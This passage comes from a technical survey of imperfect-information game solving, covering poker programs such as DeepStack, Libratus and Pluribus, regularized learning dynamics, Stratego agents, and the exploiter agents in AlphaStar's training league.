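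A finer abstraction can increase exploitability even when the solver finds its exact equilibrium. For example, suppose a game has three actions, where B beats A by 1 point, C beats B by 2, and A and C draw. If the abstraction contains only A, both players choose A, which loses 1 to its best response, B. If it contains A and B, both choose B, which loses 2 to C. The finer abstraction is closer to the real game, but its equilibrium is twice as exploitable because it protects only against the opponent actions that the abstraction includes. The nine-action game in *Anytime PSRO* has the same structure.

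The last two rows of the table show how much exploitability depends on the choice of strategy within an abstraction. CFR-BR used the same abstraction as Hyperborean 2011, but searched for the strategy with the lowest exploitability in the real game instead of an equilibrium of the abstract one. This reduced exploitability by about two-thirds. The small change in the loss to Cepheus was within the margin of error.

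### Solving the rest of the game during play

Programs for no-limit hold'em typically used abstractions with around 10¹⁴ decision points, a tiny fraction of the number in the full game. One such program, Claudico, lost to a team of professionals in 2015 by 91 thousandths of a big blind per hand. To play better, programs needed to work out their play in more detail as each hand developed.

Chess programs look several moves ahead and estimate the value of the positions where they stop. Brown and Sandholm use rock-paper-scissors to show why this method fails with hidden information. Suppose player one moves first, in secret, and looks one move ahead, assuming player two will play all three actions equally often. Rock, Paper and Scissors then all seem to be worth zero, so player one might as well always choose Rock. Player two can beat this by always choosing Paper. The position after Rock has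 no fixed value, because its value depends on how often player one plays Rock.

A program that already has a strategy for the whole game faces a similar problem when it tries to improve the last part. Suppose the strategy predicts that an opponent who reaches a certain point has a strong hand one time in five. Under the strategy, strong hands earn the opponent 1 chip and weak hands lose 1, so the opponent averages −0.6. A new plan that gives strong hands 3 chips and takes 2 from weak hands looks better because it lowers that average to −1.0. But if the opponent responds by reaching this point only with strong hands, it earns 3 chips each time instead of 1.

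Safe subgame solving rules out the new plan by requiring that no opposing hand earn more than it could have earned against the old strategy. In 2014, Neil Burch, Michael Johanson and Michael Bowling built this requirement into the solver by letting the opponent, after seeing its hand, either play on or leave with the value that hand had against the old strategy. The solver then searches for a strategy that makes playing on no better than leaving. The resulting strategy is no more exploitable than the old one, apart from errors in the solution.

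### DeepStack

DeepStack, by researchers in Alberta and Prague, applies this idea at every decision and never stores a complete strategy. As a hand progresses, it keeps only two lists: the probability that it holds each possible hand, given its actions so far, and a limit on what each opposing hand may earn. Before each move, it uses these lists to solve the next part of the game, then discards the solution after playing the move.

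DeepStack doesn't need to update the lists when the opponent bets. It solves the next problem with the actual pot. This avoids a common weakness of abstraction, where a program must treat an unusual bet as the nearest size in its abstraction.

The solver looks ahead to the end of the current betting round, or to the end of the hand in the last two rounds. When it stops before the end of the hand, a neural network estimates what each hand is worth to each player. The estimate depends on the pot, the public cards and the probabilities of both players' hands, so it changes as the solver changes its strategy. This deals with the problem in the rock-paper-scissors example.

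The network learned from 10 million random situations after the fourth public card, which took 175 core-years to solve, and 1 million after the third, which took half a year on one graphics card. During play, a single graphics card solved each situation in under five seconds.

*DeepStack* proves that exploitability is at most k₁ε + k₂/√T, where ε is the network's error, T is the number of CFR rounds per decision, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. The program that played people had no such guarantee, because it considered only a few bet sizes to save time.

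In late 2016, DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 self-described professionals and won 492 mbb/g, or 486 after a correction for luck. Only 11 players finished the 3,000 hands that the organisers had asked for, and DeepStack beat 10 of them by a statistically significant margin. Cash prizes went only to the top three players.

### Libratus and Pluribus

Libratus, by Brown and Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University, faced stronger opposition in January 2017, when it beat four professional specialists in heads-up no-limit hold'em by 147 mbb/g over 120,000 hands. Before the match, it used Monte Carlo CFR to compute a blueprint, which is a strategy for an abstraction of the whole game. It followed the blueprint early in each hand and switched to safe subgame solving later. If the opponent made a bet that wasn't in the abstraction, Libratus solved the remaining game again with that bet included.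 Carnegie Mellon University reports that Libratus used about 15 million core hours to develop its strategy and 1,400 processor cores during play.

Pluribus is Brown and Sandholm's 2019 program for six-player no-limit hold'em. They computed its blueprint strategy in eight days on one server, using 12,400 core hours, and estimate that this would have cost about $144 on rented computers. They used Monte Carlo CFR with linear discounting in the early iterations, and in 95% of iterations they skipped actions whose regret was extremely negative. The blueprint considered between 1 and 14 bet sizes at each decision.

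Pluribus follows the blueprint mainly in the first betting round and searches during later ones. Where its search stops, each player can choose among four ways of playing the rest of the hand: the blueprint or one of three versions of it, which fold, call or raise more often. Pluribus uses these options instead of a neural network like DeepStack's. A strategy that works only against the blueprint therefore does badly in the search. In live play, Pluribus ran on just 28 CPU cores.

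*An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold'em* (Discover) reports that Pluribus won 48 mbb/g over 10,000 hands and 12 days against groups of five professionals. CFR is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium with six players, so the evidence for Pluribus's strength comes from its results rather than a proof.

### Beyond poker

ReBeL, which Facebook AI Research published in 2020, combines this kind of search with self-play, so its network learns from situations that arise in its own games rather than from randomly generated ones, as DeepStack's did. Each search produces better value estimates, which train the network for the next search. The method provably approaches an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, and it beat a top professional at heads-up no-limit hold'em with much less built-in poker knowledge than earlier programs.

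Student of Games, published by Schmid and colleagues in 2023, uses one algorithm for games with and without hidden information. Its search method, growing-tree CFR, alternates between running rounds of CFR and adding promising positions to the search tree. Student of Games played chess and Go strongly, though not as well as the best specialised programs. It also beat the strongest openly available program for no-limit hold'em and the best one for Scotland Yard, a board game in which several players hunt a hidden opponent. *SpinGPT* (2025), a paper on training a language model to play poker, reports that newer approaches had not overtaken CFR in that game.

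All these search methods become impractical when there are too many positions to consider. In heads-up hold'em, the two players can hold about 1.6 million combinations of cards, and a program must in principle consider every combination consistent with what both players know. In Fog of War chess, where players see only their own pieces and the squares these can move to, the number of positions to consider can reach 10¹⁸. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) gives an example of two very different positions, each two moves into the game. To rule out one when the other is real, a program would have to follow nine levels of "I think that you think that...".

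The program Obscuro reasons about what each player knows for only a few levels. It ignores a position if it knows that the opponent knows that it knows the position isn't the real one. Before each move, it lists every position consistent with what it has seen, usually no more than a million, and samples a few hundred of them. It builds a small game from these and its earlier calculations, then solves and expands that game until time runs out, using predictive CFR+ as the solver and the chess engine Stockfish to estimate the value of new positions. It then chooses among at most three moves, and randomises only when it estimates that this is safe.

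Obscuro scored 85.1% in 1,000 games against the previous best program. From more than 120 games against people, including the top-ranked player, Zhang and Sandholm conclude that it is stronger than any human. These match results do not bound its exploitability, however. Zhang and Sandholm acknowledge that ignoring positions can discard something that matters to the decision. Obscuro also plays the solver's last policy, but the convergence proof for predictive CFR+ covers only the average policy.

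## Can the final policy reach equilibrium without averaging?

In two-player zero-sum games, the final policy can reach equilibrium without averaging if training adds a suitable penalty. Last-iterate convergence means that the players' current policies approach an equilibrium, so training can stop and keep only the last ones. The standard guarantees for fictitious play and CFR cover only the average policies.

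The difference matters most for neural networks. Averaging two tables of probabilities is easy, but averaging the weights of two networks doesn't produce a network that plays their average policy. *The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) notes that it isn't clear how to compute such a network. The workarounds, such as the imitation network in neural fictitious self-play, take a lot of computation.

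### How a penalty stops the circling

Take a game in which each player has two actions. The table shows what Row wins from Column:

| | Column's first action | Column's second action |
|---|---|---|
| Row's first action | 2 | −1 |
| Row's second action | −1 | 1 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose their first action 40% of the time, and Row wins 0.2 per game on average.

Let x be the probability that Row chooses its first action, and y the probability that Column does. Row's first action earns 3y − 1 and its second earns 1 − 2y, so the first earns 5y − 2 more. Under the continuous version of multiplicative weights, Row's log-odds, ln(x/(1 − x)), change at this rate, and Column's log-odds change at a rate of 2 − 5x. The players' strategies circle the equilibrium forever, as in rock-paper-scissors.

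Now penalise predictability by giving each player a bonus of α times its policy's entropy, a measure of randomness that is highest when both actions are equally likely. Researchers call α the temperature. The rates of change become

- for Row's log-odds, 5y − 2 − α × (Row's log-odds)
- for Column's log-odds, 2 − 5x − α × (Column's log-odds)

The new terms pull both players towards 50/50. The proof that unregularized learning goes in cycles depends on a set of starting points keeping its volume as the players learn. With the new terms, that volume shrinks in proportion to e^(−2αt), so play no longer has to return to where it began.

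With the bonus, play also settles at a single point, where both rates are zero. The usual measure of how far a policy π is from a target π* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum over actions of π*(a) × ln(π*(a)/π(a)). The two players' combined divergence from this point falls at least as fast as e^(−αt), whereas without the bonus their combined divergence from the equilibrium never changes.

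That point is an equilibrium of the game with the bonus, called a quantal response equilibrium. At α = 1, Row chooses its first action about 49% of the time and Column about 39%. In the original game, a best response to Column's policy earns Row 0.218, and a best response to Row's policy holds Row to 0.023. Exploitability is half the difference, or about 0.10. Lowering α to 0.1 moves Row to about 41%, while Column stays at about 39%. This cuts exploitability to 0.016, but the guaranteed speed of convergence falls tenfold.

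### Regularized Nash Dynamics

An entropy bonus amounts to a penalty for departing from the uniform policy. Any other policy can serve as the reference, and a reference that was already an equilibrium would cause no distortion, because the players could play it without paying a penalty. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe Regularized Nash Dynamics (R-NaD), which moves the reference towards equilibrium in stages:

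1. **Transform the reward.** Whenever a player takes action a, subtract α × ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)) from its reward and add the same amount to the opponent's. An action that the player uses twice as often as the reference costs it 0.69α each time. Passing the charge to the opponent keeps the game zero-sum.
2. **Let play converge.** Run replicator dynamics on the transformed game until the policies settle at its only fixed point.
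3. **Reset the reference.** Make the fixed point the new reference and return to step 1.

In the two-action game, starting from a uniform reference with α = 1, the stages end as follows:

| Stage | Row's first action | Column's first action | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 0.250 |
| 1 | 49% | 39% | 0.098 |
| 2 | 43% | 35% | 0.078 |
| 3 | 39% | 37% | 0.050 |
| 4 | 38% | 39% | 0.041 |
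| 5 | 39% | 41% | 0.030 |
| 6 | 40% | 41% | 0.017 |

The penalty is as strong in stage 6 as in stage 1, but it pulls towards a better policy. If a stage ended at its reference, the penalty there would be zero, and the players would be at an equilibrium of the original game. Perolat and colleagues cite a proof that the sequence of fixed points converges to a Nash equilibrium.

A single stage may not be enough. In the paper's matching pennies example, the reference policy plays heads 99.9% of the time. With α = 0.2, the players choose heads 90% and 26% of the time at the end of the first stage, still far from the 50/50 equilibrium.

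### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, apply the penalty inside the learning step instead of changing the reward. In magnetic mirror descent, each player's next policy is the π that maximizes

(expected payoff of π) − α × KL(π, magnet) − (1/η) × KL(π, current policy)

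The payoff term favors actions that do well against the opponent's current policy. The α term pulls π towards a fixed reference, the magnet. The last term keeps π near the current policy, and a smaller η means a smaller step. The formula has an exact solution:

new probability ∝ [current probability × magnet probability^(αη) × e^(η × payoff)]^(1/(1+αη))

With α = 0 this is multiplicative weights, which cycles. With a uniform magnet, each step adds η times the payoff difference to a player's log-odds, then divides the sum by 1 + αη. In the two-action game, with both players at 50/50, α = 1 and η = 0.25, Row's log-odds go from 0 to (0.25 × 0.5)/1.25 = 0.1. Row moves to 52.5% and Column to 47.5%.

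Sokota and colleagues proved that each step divides the distance from the regularized equilibrium by at least 1 + αη, provided that the step size η is at most α/L², where L is the largest absolute payoff, here 2. At α = 1 the largest permitted step size is 0.25, and about ten steps reduce the distance tenfold. Weakening the penalty to α = 0.1 lowers the largest permitted step size to 0.025, and the same reduction may then take about 920 steps.

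R-NaD converges to a Nash equilibrium, while magnetic mirror descent with a fixed magnet and temperature converges to a quantal response equilibrium. Holeček and Lisý point out that the exploitability of magnetic mirror descent therefore stays above zero however long it runs. For it to reach a Nash equilibrium, the designer has to lower the temperature towards zero or move the magnet.

For games with many decisions, the convergence proof applies to a version that adjusts the probabilities of a player's entire sequences of moves. Neural networks use a simpler version that applies the update separately at each information set, and the evidence for that version is experimental. The simpler version was competitive with CFR on small games including Leduc poker. Sokota and colleagues describe this result as a first for a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm in self-play.

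### How fast can the last policy converge?

Whether the final policy reaches equilibrium depends on what the players see. If they see the expected payoff of every action after each round, optimistic mirror descent converges without any penalty. It modifies multiplicative weights by replacing each player's latest payoffs with twice the latest minus the previous ones, which amounts to assuming that the most recent change will repeat. This kind of forecast, which predictive CFR+ also uses, damps the circling.

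According to the 2025 paper by Fiegel and colleagues, the exploitability of the average policy then falls as 1/t, while that of the last policy falls exponentially, at a speed that depends on the game. Yang Cai and colleagues proved in 2024 that optimistic mirror descent cannot guarantee a 1/t bound on the last policy's exploitability with the same constant in every game, although other algorithms can.

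A player often sees only its own action and the result, which researchers call bandit feedback. It can then learn very little from an opponent close to equilibrium. If Column chooses its first action 40% of the time, both of Row's actions earn 0.2 on average, so Row's results don't show how it should mix them.

Fiegel and colleagues turned this into a lower bound. Suppose Row must tell apart two games whose payoffs differ by ε, while Column plays at a distance δ from its equilibrium policy. Each round gives Row evidence proportional to (δε)², and Row needs a fixed total amount of evidence. If Column can play any policy, δ can stay large, and Row can detect differences of about t^(−1/2) after t rounds. If Column's own policy has to converge, δ shrinks over time, and Row can detect only differences of about t^(−1/4). Halving exploitability then takes 16 times as many rounds instead of 4.

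*Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026) presents the first algorithm that fully matches this bound. Like DREAM, the algorithm divides each result by the probability of the action that produced it. It counters the resulting noise with a penalty of −Σ ln π(a), which rises steeply as any probability approaches zero and keeps every update bounded. The guarantee holds at every round without fixing the length of training in advance, and it extends to games with many decisions. The constants in the bound would be large in theory, though Fiegel and colleagues conjecture that they would be reasonable in practice.

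*Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) shows that the penalty for bandit feedback disappears if each player also sees what the opponent did. The best achievable rates, ignoring logarithmic factors, are:

| What each player sees | Average policy | Last policy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff of every action | 1/t | 1/t |
| Own action and result | t^(−1/2) | t^(−1/4) with high probability, t^(−1/3) in expectation |
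| Own action, result and opponent's action | t^(−1/2) | t^(−1/2) |

A program that plays both sides of a simulated game has access to both players' actions, so the slower rate need not limit self-play. However, all these rates are proved only for policies stored as tables, not for neural networks.

### A running average as the reference

R-NaD's reference stays frozen between resets and becomes outdated. Savcı (2026), in *GARIP*, a preprint by an independent researcher, replaces it with the policy's own running average. Each round has three steps:

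1. Take an optimistic step.
2. Mix the result with a small share, 2% by default, of the running average.
3. Update the running average.

Once a policy stops changing, it equals its own average, so the mixing has no effect. Any fixed point that gives every action positive probability is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and the penalty never has to shrink.

Savcı reports NashConv, so the figures below are half the published ones. All three methods used their default settings, with no lowering of the penalty during training:

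| Game | GARIP | R-NaD | Magnetic mirror descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10×10 matrix | 0.001 | 0.047 | 0.060 |
| Random 12×6 matrix | 0.003 | 0.031 | 0.070 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.038 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Leduc poker | 0.037 | 0.12 | 0.28 |

Plain self-play ended above 1 on both matrix games. The gap between GARIP and R-NaD probably reflects the default settings more than the methods. Savcı did not tune R-NaD on poker and expects that tuning would close much of the gap there. Savcı claims only that the two methods tie when each has its best settings.

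GARIP's claimed advantage is that its defaults are safer. If R-NaD resets its reference every 200 steps, the reference is 100 steps old on average but 200 steps old just before a reset. A running average with the same mean age never gets that old. In the Coin Game, where two agents compete to collect coins on a grid, a trained exploiter made a profit against 10 of 40 R-NaD runs at this setting and none of the 40 GARIP runs. Over all the settings Savcı tried, the exploiter profited against 32% of R-NaD runs and 25% of GARIP runs, a difference within the margin of error. R-NaD was also safe when it reset every 100 steps.

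Savcı proved convergence only for play that starts near an equilibrium. In larger games, too strong a pull made the policy and its average match too early, and both stopped well short of equilibrium.

Regularization helped in Connect Four but not in Animal Shogi, a small chess-like game. Trained exploiters won 43% of their Connect Four games against GARIP and 79% against plain self-play. In Animal Shogi, they won 43% against GARIP and only 25% against plain self-play, which had become steadily harder to exploit during training and so had no cycling for the penalty to prevent.

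### Learning from fewer real games

NashDreamer, by Holeček and Lisý, aims to reduce the number of real games that training requires. It learns a model of the game from real play, then uses R-NaD or magnetic mirror descent to train policies on games generated by the model. During training, the model receives both players' actions, because with only one side's actions it couldn't separate the rules of the game from the opponent's habits. The final policies use only the information available to their own player.

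In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, where players can't see each other's marks, NashDreamer with R-NaD matched the final exploitability of ordinary R-NaD after about a quarter as many real interactions. Two other games were too large for exact calculation, so Holeček and Lisý trained ten exploiters for each seat and kept the best. These are the results after 30,000 training batches, again halved:

| Method | 13-card Goofspiel | 5×5 Battleship |
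|---|---|---|
| R-NaD | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| NashDreamer with R-NaD | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| Magnetic mirror descent | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| NashDreamer with magnetic mirror descent | 0.38 | 0.41 |

The exploitability figures are lower bounds and can be compared only with others from the same exploiter budget. R-NaD's results also varied widely between runs. The better learning rule differed between the games, and in each game the learned model improved only the better rule. In Goofspiel, the model halved R-NaD's estimated exploitability without changing its win rate in direct matches.

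The method performs poorly when chance plays a large role. In Leduc poker, the default version did worse than ordinary R-NaD because its model could not keep track of which cards the players held. Even a tuned version sometimes dealt both players the same card.

### DeepNash

Stratego was the first very large test of these ideas. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a 10×10 board and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's type stays hidden until it fights. Poker programs such as DeepStack track the probability of every hand an opponent could hold, but a Stratego player can arrange the pieces in more than 10³³ ways, which is too many to track.

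DeepMind's DeepNash (2022) used no search. Perolat and colleagues trained its neural network by self-play with R-NaD, running each stage for a fixed number of learning steps instead of waiting for convergence, then shifting gradually to the new reference policy. The network gave every legal move some probability, including blunders, so they trained it to drop very unlikely moves and filtered out the remaining obvious mistakes during play.

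Perolat and colleagues say that DeepNash converges to an approximate equilibrium, but the proof covers exact dynamics, not a neural network trained on samples. They also say that estimating a best response during training is computationally intractable in Stratego, so the main evidence is DeepNash's game results. In April 2022, it won 42 of 50 ranked games on the Gravon website and reached third place in both the yearly and all-time rankings.

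The Gravon games were an easy test of exploitability. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, report that most strong players had left the site before DeepNash played there. DeepNash's opponents didn't know they were playing a bot or that its strategy was fixed, so they had no reason to look for a weakness to exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including losses to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

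### Ataraxos

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues built a stronger Stratego program, Ataraxos, on magnetic mirror descent. Its magnet never moves. For each turn, the magnet policy picks a movable piece at random and then one of that piece's legal moves at random. Instead of moving the magnet, the training schedule lowers the penalty and the update size together:

| Training iteration | Penalty towards the magnet | Learning rate |
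|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.00002 |
| 42,000 (end) | 0.002 | 0.000005 |

The schedule follows the same logic as the step-size condition for magnetic mirror descent. Strong regularization early on allows large updates without cycling, but the updates must shrink as the regularization weakens. No theorem covers this schedule for a neural network. Sokota and colleagues found that lowering the penalty too slowly left the program weak. Lowering it too fast brought quick gains, but then the policy lost most of its randomness, learned little more and often became easy to exploit.

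The finished program does use a moving average of the network's weights to play, taken over roughly the last 1,000 training iterations. This made results more consistent between runs, but it is an average of recent weights, not of all past policies.

To check for cycling, the researchers played 22 saved versions against one another, with at least 2,000 games per pair. Later versions generally beat earlier ones. This is historical progress in Miconi's sense, but it doesn't show how well the last version would do against an opponent unlike any of the 22.

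#### Search

Ataraxos also searches before each move, without listing every possible arrangement:

1. A second network, trained on games between copies of the finished program, samples likely identities for the opponent's hidden pieces.
2. The program plays 1,000 continuations of 40 moves each, divided among the legal moves, using its own network for both sides.
3. It averages the network's estimates of the final positions to get a value for each legal move.
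4. It applies one step of magnetic mirror descent to the current decision, starting from the network's policy, and samples a move from the result.

With the settings used in matches, an estimated advantage of 0.05, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, multiplies a move's odds of being chosen by about ten. Search raised the program's Elo rating, a standard measure of playing strength, from 2095 to 2218.

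The continuations assume that the opponent plays like Ataraxos, so the values are unreliable against anyone else. When Sokota and colleagues removed the term that keeps the searched policy close to the network's, the rating fell to 1733, well below that of the program without search, because the search had overfitted to quirks of its own network.

#### Cost and results

Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000, using 16 H100 GPUs for a week and four for four days. Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash cost $3 million to $4.5 million in 2025 prices. Ataraxos learned from about 160 million games, compared with 5.5 billion for DeepNash, so its efficiency did not come only from faster code.

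In 2025, Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1 of 20 games played over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. The organisers told Niemeijer that the program would not adapt to him, gave him time to prepare between games, and paid him $100 for each win and $50 for each draw on top of a fixed fee. He could therefore look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly, which DeepNash's opponents on Gravon had no reason to do. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against visitors to that year's world championship.

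The series is better evidence of robustness than DeepNash's results, but one person has few chances to find a weakness in 20 games, whereas a trained exploiter can practise over millions.

Barrage Stratego, a variant with eight pieces per player, allowed a longer test. Niemeijer, then the top-ranked player, lost 26 to 21, with 3 draws, in 50 games against the network without search. He then played 50 games against the version with search, which used the same distribution of starting arrangements and had a similar style. He lost 31 to 14, with 5 draws, so whatever he had learned from the first 50 games did not make up for the search.

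## What do dedicated exploiter agents add to a training league?

Exploiters in a league train alongside the main agent, whereas those described so far mostly tested finished agents. When an exploiter finds a weakness, its policy joins the pool of opponents, and the main agent has to learn to beat it. In the experiments below, main agents that trained with exploiters usually beat those that trained without them. There is much less evidence that exploiters reduce exploitability, because few of the researchers trained a new exploiter against the finished agent.

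The best-known league produced DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the real-time strategy game StarCraft II. Two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy each other's buildings, but each sees only what is near its own units. A game lasts about ten minutes, with roughly 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. Each player uses one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), each with its own units and buildings. Many strategies beat one another in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors.

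### How the AlphaStar league worked

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, first trained a network to imitate human play, using 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. The network could also take a summary of a player's strategy as input, including the first 20 units and buildings the player made. Every agent in the league started from this imitation policy and was penalized for departing from it during reinforcement learning.

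Twelve agents then trained at the same time for 44 days. From time to time, the system saved a frozen copy of an agent, called a player, and added it to the league. By the end there were almost 900 players. The three types of agent differed in their opponents, in when they added players, and in whether they ever started again from the imitation policy:

| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
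|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3 (one per race) | 3 (one per race) | 6 (two per race) |
| Opponents | 35% current main agents, 50% all past players, 15% past main agents they can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Current main agents, with some games against past main agents if the exploiter wins less than 20% | All past players |
| Add a player | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
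| Start again | Never | After adding each player | With a 25% chance after adding each player |

At about 50,000 steps per second, 2 billion training steps take about 11 hours. A main exploiter therefore had at most 22 hours to find a way to beat the main agents before it started again.

Exploiters can be useful without being good all-round players. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a post announcing the results, compares them to friends who help a StarCraft player practise by exposing the player's flaws. A main exploiter may settle on a surprise attack that most opponents would stop easily, but as long as the attack beats the main agents, training pushes them to learn the defence. League exploiters look for strategies that no player in the league can beat, and main exploiters don't train against league exploiters. Resetting an exploiter to the imitation policy lets it try something different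 instead of refining the same attack.

AlphaStar played its evaluation games with a single network per race, and its main agents kept learning throughout training. A PSRO agent is instead a mixture of frozen policies, so the convergence results for PSRO and fictitious play don't apply to AlphaStar.

### Prioritized fictitious self-play

In a league of hundreds of players, the equal weights of fictitious play waste many games on opponents that the agent already beats almost every time. AlphaStar instead used prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP), which chooses past opponents according to the agent's win rate against them:

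probability of facing opponent B = f(win rate against B) ÷ Σ f(win rate against C)

The sum is over all candidate opponents C. The usual weighting was f(x) = (1 − x)^p, which favors the hardest opponents more strongly as p increases. Main exploiters and struggling main agents used f(x) = x(1 − x), which favors opponents of similar strength.

Suppose an agent beats three past opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. The weights with p = 1 are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, which add up to 1.4, so the agent plays the third opponent in 0.8/1.4, or 57%, of these games:

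| Win rate against the opponent | Equal weights | (1 − x) | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 7% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 36% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 57% | 71% | 32% |

This weighting matters most when an exploiter has found a rare weakness. Suppose an agent always beats 99 of the league's 100 past players and always loses to the other. With equal weights, the agent wins 99% of its games and meets the player that beats it in only 1% of them. With the (1 − x)^p weighting, it plays that opponent every time until it starts to win.

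Vinyals and colleagues describe this as a smooth approximation of maximizing the worst-case result, whereas fictitious play maximizes the average. Their interpretation doesn't prove convergence.

### What the ablations found

Vinyals and colleagues also ran ablations, which are experiments that remove or replace one component at a time. To save computation, they used one map, Protoss against Protoss, and 10 billion training steps, compared with about 190 billion for each main agent in the full league. Adding the two types of exploiter gave these results:

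| League | Elo rating of the main agent | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

The Elo ratings come from games against a fixed set of test agents, on a scale where the game's built-in elite bot scores 603. Relative population performance compares two leagues by having every agent in one play every agent in the other. The score is the result at the equilibrium of the resulting meta-game, where each league plays its best mixture of agents against the other's.

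A separate experiment used only main agents to compare ways of choosing training opponents. The researchers measured forgetting as each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Training opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally (fictitious self-play) | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions chosen by PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
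| Current version only (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half PFSP | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play was almost as strong as the best method by Elo but forgot much more. Mixing in past opponents removed most of the forgetting without reducing strength, so a ranking by Elo alone would not have shown the main benefit.

Human data made a much larger difference than exploiters. Without it, the agent's rating was 149, below the built-in very easy bot's 418. Starting from the imitation policy raised the rating to 1,020, adding the penalty for departing from that policy raised it to 1,400, and adding the strategy summaries raised it to 1,540. The exploiters also depended on human data because they restarted from the imitation policy, so they probably found mostly weaknesses that variations on human play could expose.

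### Did the exploiters make AlphaStar less exploitable?

Vinyals and colleagues present relative population performance as a measure of exploitability, but it considers only opponents in the two leagues being compared. For example, a league with Rock and Paper gets the best possible score against a league with only Rock by always playing Paper, which loses every game to Scissors. A higher score therefore shows that a league can handle the other league's agents, but not that it can handle opponents found in neither league.

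The Elo test has a similar limit, because it may favor agents from leagues with exploiters. Its opponents included 17 agents that followed strategies the researchers had picked by hand, plus the first 20 main agents and 20 league exploiters from a full league, and agents trained with exploiters have already practised against opponents of the same kind. Adding exploiters may also have increased total training if the step limit applied to each agent separately. A more direct test would freeze the main agent from each version of the league, train new exploiters against it with the same training budget, and compare the exploiters' win rates.

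The full league provides other evidence of robustness. Over the 44 days, the main agents beat a growing share of the 17 hand-picked strategies, none of which they had trained against. Recent players got most of the weight in the league's equilibrium, which suggests little cycling. Among the Protoss players, the researchers found about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved at least one exploiter but only about 200 among main agents alone. (They counted a cycle only if each player beat the next at least 70% of the time.)

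The main exploiters' win rate also fell as training went on. Vinyals and colleagues take this as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. But it would also happen if the exploiters had too little time to learn how to beat stronger opponents, as with Timbers and colleagues' chess exploiter. Later work on StarCraft supports this second explanation.

### Results against people

AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts on Battle.net, the game's official online matchmaking service. The final version played 30 games with each race and won 25 with Protoss and 18 each with Terran and Zerg. It was rated above 99.8% of ranked players and reached Grandmaster, the top tier, with every race. The imitation policy alone was rated above 84% of players.

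The ladder measures strength against opponents who don't know whom they are playing. Vinyals and colleagues chose these conditions to keep the opposition roughly the same, and they state that the test does not directly measure exploitation under repeated play. They stopped testing an earlier version after 50 games, when its anonymity was compromised. As with DeepNash on Gravon, the players had no reason to search for a weakness to reuse.

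Even so, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) report in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* that recorded games show Grandmaster players easily beating AlphaStar with unusual strategies such as the cannon rush. In a cannon rush, a Protoss player builds attacking towers near the opponent's base early in the game. Huang and colleagues say that AlphaStar rarely scouted effectively, so it knew too little about what its opponent was doing to respond in time.

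Vinyals and colleagues had included a cannon rush among the 17 hand-picked test strategies. AlphaStar's results against their trained version of the attack evidently didn't predict how it would do against people who used the attack well. The professional player Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz also said he could still spot some of the system's weaknesses.

AlphaStar's own play could be narrow, too. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong et al., 2020) found from the same recordings that AlphaStar built only four types of unit in its Zerg-against-Zerg games on Battle.net. Predictable players are easier to exploit, though this finding doesn't prove that AlphaStar was exploitable.

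### Exploiters on a smaller budget

Han and colleagues at Tencent tried to reproduce AlphaStar's method with 144 GPUs. Their system generated games at about 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed, and they trained only Zerg against Zerg on one map. In several attempts, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, and the whole league used few unit types.

Tencent's researchers attribute their exploiters' weakness to repeatedly resetting them to the imitation policy. AlphaStar's exploiters could catch up with the main agents quickly after a reset because their imitation policy was already fairly strong. Tencent's was weaker, and giving each exploiter as many training steps as in AlphaStar would have taken more than ten days per attempt. With fewer steps, the exploiters could hardly threaten a main agent that was never reset.

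Han and colleagues therefore changed how exploiters start:

- Specific exploiters start from one of six imitation policies, each trained further on games that feature a particular unit or strategy, such as an early attack with workers.
- Adaptive evolutionary exploiters continue from an earlier exploiter that wins 20% to 50% of its games against the current main agent. If one earlier exploiter wins 48% and another 40%, the new one continues from the first. If none is in that range, it starts again from an imitation policy.

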